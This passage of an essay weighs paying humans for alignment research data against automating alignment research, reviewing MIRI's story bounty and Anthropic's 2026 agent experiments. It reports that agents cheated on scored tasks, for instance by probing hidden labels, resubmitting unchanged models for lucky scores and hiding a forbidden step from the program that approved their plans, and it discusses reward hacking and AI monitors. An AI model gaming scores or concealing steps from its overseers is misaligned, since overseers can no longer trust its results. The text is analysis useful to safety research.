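Most authors had written very little, while six had written more than 60 articles each. The imbalance was greatest in foundations, which contained most of the field's seminal work but had few links to the applied groups. A model trained on this corpus would therefore learn conceptual research largely from a few people, and could also learn any mistakes they shared.

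The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers they cite. They used it to search a large set of recent AI papers and found many relevant ones they had missed, which explained a puzzling drop in publications. So even a small model could learn to recognize alignment research, though that is far from knowing which research is right.

They did train one language model on the corpus, a version of the open six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, but presented it only as a prototype for summarising articles. This is weak evidence for or against the data argument, because a model that small would probably have been poor at research whatever its training data.

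Volunteers have continued the collection. Their *AI Alignment Research Dataset* contains 14,271 documents and comes with a warning to be careful when training a text-generating model on the LessWrong posts, because they dwell on doom. The supply of new papers is also growing fast, as the rise in safety papers at the main conferences showed. But if step 2 is still true, good examples are scarce, and the files don't mark which ones are good.

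Some people suggested training a model on forum posts labelled with their author and reader score, then asking it for a high-scoring post. That is clever, but it selects for what forum readers liked. The ELK contest may have produced more useful material, because the organisers published counterexamples alongside the main strategies, and a flawed proposal is much more instructive when its flaw is shown.

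Published work also leaves out most of the research process. A ten-page paper may follow a year of wrong turns, and a model trained only on the paper can't learn how the researchers noticed them. So some people want alignment researchers to keep their document histories, record their screens and meetings, and occasionally talk through what they are doing. Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of models, estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10% to 20% longer. For a researcher who costs $380,000 a year, as an Anthropic fellow does, constant narration would cost $38,000 to $76,000 a year, while document histories would cost almost nothing. Privacy and security are probably bigger problems than the money, and some researchers would hate working this way.

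This is the cheapest way to act on the data argument, since the researchers are already doing the work. It doesn't help if there are too few of them or they are going in the wrong direction.

### A million dollars for annotated stories

Paying people to write a new kind of text is harder than collecting text that already exists. In November 2021, MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered up to $1.2 million for stories annotated with their writers' reasoning (MIRI, 2021). MIRI wanted the stories for an alignment experiment, to test whether a language model trained to write down its thoughts would be easier to understand and correct, rather than as examples of alignment research.

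Each story was a text adventure, in which a player types what the hero does and a narrator describes what happens next. In MIRI's sample, the hero is a new student at a magical academy and hears a shout at breakfast. In the notes, the narrator writes that a friend called Lior knows the shout came from Morven, a fire mage, but doesn't know that Morven is fighting a zombie. Lior will therefore worry about a fire. In the next line of the story, Lior hopes that Morven isn't about to burn the place down.

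If a model learned to write such notes and really used them, its operators could read them to see where the story was going. They could also change a note, for example so that Lior knows about the zombie, and check whether the story changed to match.

MIRI asked for stories of about 1,000 steps, or 300,000 words, with notes making up most of the words. It estimated that one story would take a skilled author two months and guessed that the experiment needed about 100 stories, or 20 years of writing. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce 100 more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, or someone he chose would decide which stories were good enough.

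The first ten prizes were equivalent to $120,000 a year for a writer. The $1 million came to only $10,000 a story, or $60,000 a year, and it also had to cover pay for whoever organised the work.

In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial story, which was 266 steps long. MIRI was then paying $20 a step for partial stories, so it paid about $5,300 for that one. In March 2023 it announced that the $20,000 prizes were no longer available and that it would pay $10 a step for new stories. It closed the project in May 2024.

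MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that MIRI hoped to build the dataset and to use a bounty of over a million dollars to attract someone able to build an organisation around it, but that neither hope worked out. MIRI had said from the start that it had more ideas than people who could carry them out, and its own private attempt in mid-2021 had gone too slowly.

Plenty of people were willing to write, and the newsletter thanks "the many writers" who contributed, so premise 2 of the pay-people-now argument held up reasonably well for the writing itself. The project lacked a manager who understood the purpose of the stories well enough to judge them without constantly asking MIRI. The fellowships have a similar problem with mentors. A bounty seems a poor way to recruit either, because people with those skills can earn a salary elsewhere without the risk of having their work rejected and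 going unpaid.

The delay also mattered because, as MIRI pointed out, a dataset it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful two years later. In January 2022, two months after the announcement, researchers at Google showed that a few worked examples in a prompt were enough to make large models reason in writing. Later models learned to do this at length through reinforcement learning. Their written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what they are doing, so MIRI's question is still a good one, but researchers can study it without 20 years of annotated adventures. Training data commissioned now could also become less useful before it is finished, especially if it takes years to write.

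### What companies pay experts to write

A reader of MIRI's announcement asked whether someone could claim the bounty by buying the stories from a company that specialises in training data. By 2026 such companies had become a large industry.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. After losing her work to AI, she found a job at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. The several hundred people on her first project wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours. Nobody told her whose model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

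Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Specialists can earn a lot by training AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the typical advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another. By comparison, MIRI's first prizes came to roughly $60 an hour if an author worked full time for two months.

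There is little public sign that alignment research is part of this trade. These accounts describe work in fields such as law, medicine, finance, engineering and copywriting, which have many customers. Some of the work could still be for alignment research, since people like Katya don't know what their work is for. An AI company may also have less need to buy alignment examples, because it employs alignment researchers and could train on their internal notes and code.

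The obstacle is probably researchers' time rather than money. Paying 100 alignment researchers $400 an hour to spend 200 hours each writing worked examples would cost $8 million, which is very little for a company that already spends heavily on expert data. But it would also take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, from a small group of people. Jan Leike made the same point about asking alignment researchers to label examples. Lawyers are easier to hire in large numbers because there are many more of them.

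### Scores instead of examples

The experts' checklists are there because models can learn from scores as well as from examples, which weakens step 1 of the data argument.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times without being shown a solution, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software is the standard case because a computer can check whether a program runs and gives the right output. 凤凰网 describes coding as an exception for this reason. Models could improve at coding by trial and error, while chatbots trained on human ratings were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be very useful.

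The data argument is therefore weak for outcome-gradable tasks, which a fixed measure can score without expert judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents improved alignment methods by running experiments and trying to raise benchmark scores. AI has also proved theorems that no person had proved, so it can't have copied the proofs. Human work still gives the AI a starting point. The alignment agents, for example, began with a survey of earlier research.

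A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so companies pay professionals to write criteria for scoring them. This is still human data, but each piece provides more training than it used to. An ideal answer gives a model one example to imitate, whereas a good list of criteria can score thousands of different answers, including some better than its author could have written.

The danger is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a checklist gives credit for discussing objections to a research proposal, a model might learn to discuss several weak objections and leave out the one that shows the proposal won't work. The people who want to record researchers at work sometimes give this as a reason to prefer imitation, since training a model to copy people does less to reward such tricks. But a model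 trained this way will probably level off near human ability, although it could still be much faster and run in many copies.

Checklists are only as good as the judgement of the people who write them. A lawyer who writes a checklist for a contract knows what a good contract looks like, but alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research looks like.

### Can an AI learn to correct its teachers?

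Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had argued that developers could eventually hand alignment research over to AI. Yudkowsky asked him how people could come to trust an AI's arguments if they can't tell which alignment arguments are good.

His example was Open Philanthropy in 2020. Suppose the foundation believed that human-level AI would arrive around 2050, and wanted an AI to tell it honestly whether that belief was groundless and owed more to social conformity than to evidence. In this scenario, it can train the AI only on its own writing. It also runs essay contests for criticism of its views, but the judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those essays and verdicts would learn to reassure the judges too, and its training would reward it for repeating the foundation's mistakes.

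The example was a little unfair because, as another participant replied, Ajeya Cotra's report for the foundation had given about a 15% chance of such AI before 2036, so 2050 was the middle of a wide range. But Yudkowsky's general point still holds. He agreed that machine learning can often get from "I can verify whether this problem was solved" to a model that solves it. When people can't verify solutions, he expected training to find the flaws in whatever they used instead. He thought MIRI would have the same problem if it trained an AI on its own opinions.

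Clymer first answered with a thought experiment in which an AI is trained to imitate a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it then build and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, and the process repeats for a year and so on, up to decades. Each step is small, so each imitation should be able to tell whether the next one is faithful. Critics thought this failed in several ways. One objection was that many three-month thinkers can't always replace one six-month thinker, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones. Nate Soares makes the same complaint about hiring many researchers at once.

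Clymer then said that he didn't expect developers to do it that way. He expected them to train AI on many tasks with checkable answers, then adjust it on harder tasks. He describes the second step in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, where he argues that graders don't need to know the right answer to a hard question if they can recognise good ways of looking for it. They could reward an AI for revising its conclusions when the evidence changes and for noticing what it is unsure about.

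He would have them practise on questions where they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. If the AI learns to improve its beliefs, it can start with its teachers' mistakes and later correct them.

To find out whether this had worked, developers could withhold recent alignment research from the training data, say from 2020 to 2025, and see how much of it the AI can discover for itself. An AI that had only absorbed its teachers' opinions as of 2020 would do badly on this test. The test also makes good use of existing human research, since testing needs far fewer examples than training does.

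However, a serious weakness of the exam is that it contains only questions that people can now grade. An AI that does well on it has shown that it can do research, but the worry is whether it will report its findings honestly when nobody can check them. One critic pointed out that a capable AI might be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate, and behave differently in each case. Developers could hide that difference by restricting what the AI knows, but the critic thought this would plausibly cripple it for many kinds of research.

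Marking the exam isn't simple either, because much alignment research from those years remains in dispute. The most popular idea in the 2022 ELK contest was to reward a reporter for helping a second AI. An AI that reinvented this idea would get a high mark for matching the record, even though the organisers had a counterexample.

The same critic thought that training an AI to reason well would produce reasoning that *looks* good. Critics of automated research call such output slop, meaning subtly bad work that takes an expert a long time to tell from good work. Clymer replied that an AI that was really trying to improve its work would look for those subtle errors itself. He admits that his argument depends on the AI really trying, and that his proposal fails if the AI is badly misaligned to begin with, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on detecting and preventing such misalignment.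 He argues that if an AI is about as earnest as a human researcher, relying on it is no worse than relying on the human.

In that case, people no longer need to write down good answers to the hard questions of alignment, but they do need a way to tell an honest AI from one that is pretending to be honest. More examples of alignment research would help a model become capable but would do little to show whether it is honest.

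### Why not spend the billion dollars now?

The discussion under Clymer's post also contains one of the clearest versions of the pay-people-now argument. A commenter, probably Ryan Greenblatt, had said that fairly ordinary machine learning research could do a lot to reduce the risk, so an AI that could do week-long projects without any interesting ideas of its own might speed up safety work by five to ten times. A critic replied that anyone who believed this should write out the plan and ask Open Philanthropy to "throw a billion dollars toward every available ML-research-capable human" immediately.

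He replied that some of this work is ready to start and people should start it, but that money alone wouldn't be enough because the work isn't very easy to check or scale up. He thought getting the machine learning community to do it well would probably be harder than getting AIs to. Much of it would also be far easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on. He guessed that a huge amount of such research, done very well at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%.

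After reading a draft of the plan, the critic accepted that much of it couldn't begin yet because it needed AI systems that didn't exist. He still thought 5% was too optimistic, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. He also wasn't sure that weak AI would beat human researchers if you include the time people would spend supervising it.

If the most useful alignment research has to wait for better models, that is a problem for premise 2 of the pay-people-now argument. It is also a problem for the data argument, because nobody can write examples of that research in advance.

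### Data or feedback?

A January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, allows a rough comparison between a shortage of data and a shortage of ways to check results. Its author asked which areas of AI research AI will speed up tenfold first. The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, each from 1 to 10, where 10 means easiest for AI to speed up.

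These ratings combine one person's judgements, made after about a week of work, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The author skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on each area before asking the AI models for their ratings. The author's ratings count for five eighths of the final number and the AI ratings for three eighths. For data, the author also considered how many papers Google Scholar lists.

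Each area's total is a weighted average of its seven ratings. Safety areas average 5.21 and capabilities areas 6.45, a capabilities lead of about 1.2 points. A factor's share of that lead is

share = *w* × (*C* − *S*) / 8.6

where *w* is the weight of the factor, *C* and *S* are the average ratings for capabilities and safety, and 8.6 is the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Share of the capabilities lead |
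| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Routine work rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| Limited by labor rather than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.30 |
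| Total | 8.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 1.24 |

The author rates data as much scarcer for safety than for capabilities, in line with step 2, but gives data by far the smallest weight. If funders paid for enough alignment research for safety to catch up completely on data, the capabilities lead would fall only from 1.24 points to 1.16. Catching up on feedback would remove almost all of that lead.

The forecast gives the data argument a small role mainly because its author gave data a low weight. The author is quite uncertain about the weights and says that the conclusions are sensitive to them. If data had the same weight as feedback, 2.5, the lead would grow to about 1.7 points, and catching up on data would cut it to 0.9. Every capabilities area would also rank above every safety area, whereas with the original weights three safety areas rank above research on better pretraining methods, which depends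 heavily on computing power.

That assumption seems reasonable for research that a program can score, since the AI can generate its own examples by trial and error. It is harder to defend for alignment theory, which gets 1.4 for feedback and 3 for data. Without a score to learn from, an AI has to rely more on what people have written. A weighted average misses this because it gives data the same weight whether or not there is feedback.

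A commenter disputed another row, arguing that capabilities research will involve longer tasks than the ratings imply. Developers will have to test future models on work that takes weeks or months, the commenter said, while a lot of alignment research could still proceed in short steps. If the commenter is right, safety would compare somewhat better, though a three-point advantage on that factor would add only about a third of a point.

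Safety does best in the labor row because the author, like Greenblatt, thinks safety research depends less on computing power. That is as much a reason to hire people as to use AI.

Most of the author's proposals for speeding up automated safety research are jobs for people, and many could start now. People could publish failed experiments and recordings of brainstorming sessions, write detailed research proposals that an AI could carry out, and build test models with known flaws. Publishing failed experiments and recordings adds data. Test models improve feedback, because a researcher who planted a flaw can check whether a method finds it. Based on the forecast's numbers, money would do more good if spent on feedback than on data.

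## Anthropic's experiments with AI agents and paid researchers

In 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents two alignment problems that a computer can score, and compared their results with those of human researchers. It also published hourly prices, so readers can work out what paying people instead would have cost.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People who train an AI more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong answers to learn from. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this with two language models. A small model (the teacher) labels the training examples, and researchers train a larger model (the student) on those labels, including the wrong ones. In the worst case, the student ends up only as good as its teacher. Researchers hope the student already has the ability to do the task well, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out.

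*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described how nine agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Jan Leike co-wrote the paper, and the agents are an early version of the automated alignment researcher he had planned at OpenAI. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

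The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after it learns from the teacher, and *C* is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means that the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4%.

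Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which had a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR but not the correct labels. The agents also had the two researchers' code for the published methods.

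One of the agents' methods looked for labels that seemed out of place. If the teacher prefers the longer reply in one comparison but the shorter reply in nearly every comparison that the student represents similarly, the odd label is probably a mistake. The method scored every example partly on how well its label agreed with those of similar examples, trained the student on the higher-scoring half, and reached a PGR of 0.75. The authors found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive but called this one "alien".

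People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting training examples, and this small contribution seems to have mattered a great deal. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents without hints still achieved almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR of a little under 0.7. The nine short hints therefore raised PGR by about 0.3, although Anthropic ran only one team under each condition.

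More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the idea. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also slowed progress, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

### Did the April methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tried the agents' two best methods on two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were right. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

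The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, but the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented the method badly, since they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two replies and never let it reason first. The method they tried also had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, lower than the 0.97 another method had reached. But the researchers concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

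The agents also cheated in ways none of the authors had predicted, even though the authors had worked hard to make cheating difficult. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer. For code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Some trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and built the next model on it.

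Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. Because honest agents could also submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high even without cheating. The mathematics result is better evidence that the best method works.

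### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment with paid outside researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of a small open model.

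The agents began by reading a literature survey that other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks.

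Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score well.

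The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI talks to another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

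For the human side, Anthropic recruited 28 people through the data company Surge AI. Each had written a paper on one of the ten problems and had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. Anthropic paid them $150 an hour and allowed up to eight hours for each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. A second expert reviewed each idea, and Anthropic's team implemented it and used it to train the model three times.

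The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers never saw a score, so they could not correct their methods, which probably lowered their scores a lot. A method scored zero if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities, and on three of the seven problems, no human idea both avoided such damage and scored above zero. Someone who had seen that result might have fixed it by training more gently. The agents could see their scores and revise their methods up to 150 times. The authors therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

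Anthropic illustrated the result with the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Those two methods were also very similar. Both train the model to answer a question under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so the model learns to correct falsehoods without learning to contradict everything.

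The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If all 150 were equally good and each measured score were typically off by three percentage points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. There were only about four human ideas for each problem, and the highest of four scores would be about three points too high, so luck alone would give the agents a lead of about five points.

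The tests with Petri avoid this bias, because nobody used them to choose the winner. For two problems, Anthropic ran them on methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

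Lower scores mean a safer model. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an AI in text that it processes.) On both problems, a middling method did about as well as the best one. If that is typical, a team needs enough attempts to find a decent method, but the many further attempts needed for a record score may not make the model much safer. This would strengthen the case for paying people, who can make far fewer attempts. However, the evidence covers only four methods for each of two problems, and the authors say they can't rule out a small, steady improvement.

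The winning methods also had a side effect: the trained models followed detailed instructions less reliably on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The methods passed Anthropic's check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, said that the reported methods preserve general capability. The later version says that they "largely" preserve it and leaves "reliably" out of the title.

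A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that approved its plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and Anthropic reported none of them as a winner.

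Unlike the April experiment, this one produced a promising result on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The experiment measured only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions may differ a good deal in other ways.

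### Did the agents need human ideas?

Anthropic also tested whether human ideas could help the agents. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas, which they had to try first and could then change or abandon. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For jailbreaks, Anthropic gave each of five agents a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better.

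This seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting points helped so much. One likely reason is that the August agents had first read a survey of the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The authors point out that their test doesn't show whether human ideas help in general, because every run used human ideas from the survey. In a sense, funders had already paid for those ideas by funding the earlier papers.

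The agents' winning ideas also weren't much more original than the researchers' ideas. AI judges rated how surprising each idea was on a scale from 1 to 100. The winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Anthropic accepted only methods rated above 60, the new winner did much better under Petri on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A lack of insight doesn't seem to be the main limit on these problems, since known ideas achieved a lot once the agents tried enough versions of them.

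People made more difference in an experiment from October 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the more open-ended job of designing a benchmark for other research agents. A good benchmark has to be hard, solvable and worth solving. Without human help, the agent produced one that was too easy to reveal much about Claude Opus 5, which scored 98 out of 100.

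The researchers then gave the agent two topics. One benchmark tested whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. The other tested whether an AI can avoid proposing research that others have already tried and abandoned.

| Human help | Opus 5's score on the first topic | Opus 5's score on the second topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence about the topic | 83.1 | 90.7 |
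| Detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Advice also helped later on. A run on a third topic had stalled, with Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 still scoring above 92. A person then gave three instructions, including one to set the solver a job lasting several hours. The score fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without advice.

Li and colleagues conclude that people are still pivotal in forming ideas, though they expect this to change as models improve. The evidence is thin because each benchmark had only ten tasks and the agent working alone had chosen its own topic. The detailed instructions also came with a set of sources, so it is unclear whether the instructions or the sources helped more.

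These results are compatible with Anthropic's. People had chosen the ten problems, the benchmarks and the rules before the August agents started, and a further human idea about how to raise the score added nothing measurable. Li and colleagues studied the earlier step of deciding what to measure, where a person's detailed advice was valuable.

### The price of an hour

When Anthropic announced the April result, the essay *Takes on automating alignment* suggested that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic later paid, 800 hours of human work would cost $120,000. A funder could easily have paid that, since the ELK contest awarded more than twice as much. Nine people working eight hours a day would finish the 800 hours in just over 11 working days.

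The two researchers in April worked far fewer hours than the agents. If each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. So the April experiment doesn't show that an agent achieves more than a person in the same number of hours.

The agents look better when the comparison is by cost. At $150 an hour, 112 hours of human work costs $16,800, close to the $18,000 Anthropic spent on the agents. For similar amounts of money, the people reached 0.23 and the agents 0.97. This comparison still slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones, and the agents then inherited the researchers' code. On the other hand, the $16,800 leaves out the cost of chips.

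In August, five agents ran for 48 hours each, or 240 agent-hours in total. At $4 an hour, that is $960, or $6.40 for each of 150 methods, again not counting chips. The 30 human ideas cost up to $1,200 each, or up to $36,000 in total.

| Work | Hours | Price per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers, April | 112 | $150 | $16,800 |
| Nine agents, April | 800 | $22 | about $18,000 |
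| People working as long as the April agents | 800 | $150 | $120,000 |
| Five agents on one problem, August | 240 | $4 | $960 |
| 30 human ideas on seven problems, August | up to 240 | $150 | up to $36,000 |

The 30 ideas took up to 240 hours, as many as the agents spent on a single problem. For the same $36,000, Anthropic could have given five researchers 48 hours each to work on one problem, with chips and scores. That would have been a much fairer test of the argument for paying people now. To match the agents' 150 methods, the researchers would have had to invent, program and document a new one every 1.6 hours of work. They would probably have tried fewer and chosen them more carefully, and the Petri results suggest that this might have been enough.

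April's $22 covers both the use of Claude and the chips for training other models, while August's $4 covers only the use of Claude, so the two prices don't show that agents became five times cheaper. In August, the training alone took about 75 hours of chip time, at half an hour for each of 150 methods. An agent also uses very little of Claude while it waits for a training run to finish, so longer runs lower its hourly price.

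Neither figure is directly comparable with $150 either, because an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed dividing the cost of an AI's work by the time a person would need for the same task. Using METR's data on software tasks, he put a human engineer at about $120 an hour. By his measure, the AI models cost from $0.40 to $350 an hour, depending on the model and the length of the task, though he warned that some of the prices he used were estimates.

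Ord's method gives a rough cost estimate for the August experiment. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. If all five were running, at $4 per agent-hour, that cost 6.4 × 5 × $4 = $128. The human idea took up to eight hours, so the agents cost about $16 per hour of human work replaced. Including the cost of chips would raise this hourly figure, but it would probably still be well below $150.

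### The price of checking

These prices leave out the human time needed to check the agents' work. If a person spent an hour checking each of the 150 methods, at $150 an hour, that would cost $22,500. This is more than 23 times what the agents cost in inference, so their low price would hardly matter. The checking would also take one person almost four working weeks, while the agents produced the methods in two days.

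A score makes most of this checking unnecessary, because Anthropic could examine only the methods that scored best. An hour on each of the top three costs $450. In April, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than coming up with them would have taken. They expect solutions to become harder to understand and verify if researchers keep rewarding agents only for results, and suggest training agents to be easier to follow.

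People still have to check that a benchmark's score is meaningful. Before using a benchmark in August, Anthropic's researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. If each took three minutes, checking one benchmark took two and a half hours, and checking five cost about $1,900 of the researchers' time. That is twice the cost of the agents' inference, but other teams can reuse the benchmarks.

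Anthropic also showed that a score can mislead when it is too narrow. In one run, the agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, which the agents had not seen, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the training had made the model worse. If Anthropic had used only the first benchmark, it would have thought the method a success. Wen and colleagues say that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck, which means that this kind of research is becoming check-limited.

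Cheating means that checking an agent's work takes more effort, because a cheat may be visible only in the record of what the agent did. Li and colleagues collected 169 of these records, each containing at least one cheat. The researchers had planted the cheat in 128 of them, and an agent had cheated on its own in the other 41. The typical record contained 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one command was part of a cheat.

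At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to read one record, which would cost $1,800. Reading 150 records would cost about $270,000. A person could skim much of the text, but few developers would pay anything close to that amount, so they use AI monitors.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands in an average record, and 30% of the commands it flagged were not cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic used as its monitor in August, found 55%. If it also caught only 55% of the cheating in Anthropic's experiment, the true number of cases would be about 71 instead of 39, or 4.4% of the methods. The real figure may be lower than that, because it is easier to notice that an agent has cheated than to find the exact command, and the August agents often wrote down what they were planning.

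### Which premises hold when there is a score?

The first premise of the argument for paying people now holds fairly well for tasks that can be graded by outcome. People can do this work, and on deception their best idea was close to the agents' best. Nobody has tested whether people would match the agents' scores with the same number of attempts.

The second premise, that someone could pay people to do it now, holds on a small scale. Anthropic found 28 qualified researchers for short jobs. Many more would be harder to find, and the good ones have other things to do. Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", which is consistent with a shortage of people able to lead research. If such a person spends an hour raising a score, they have less time for work that needs more judgement. An agent takes up people's time only when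 they supervise it.

The third premise, that the money is available, clearly holds at these prices.

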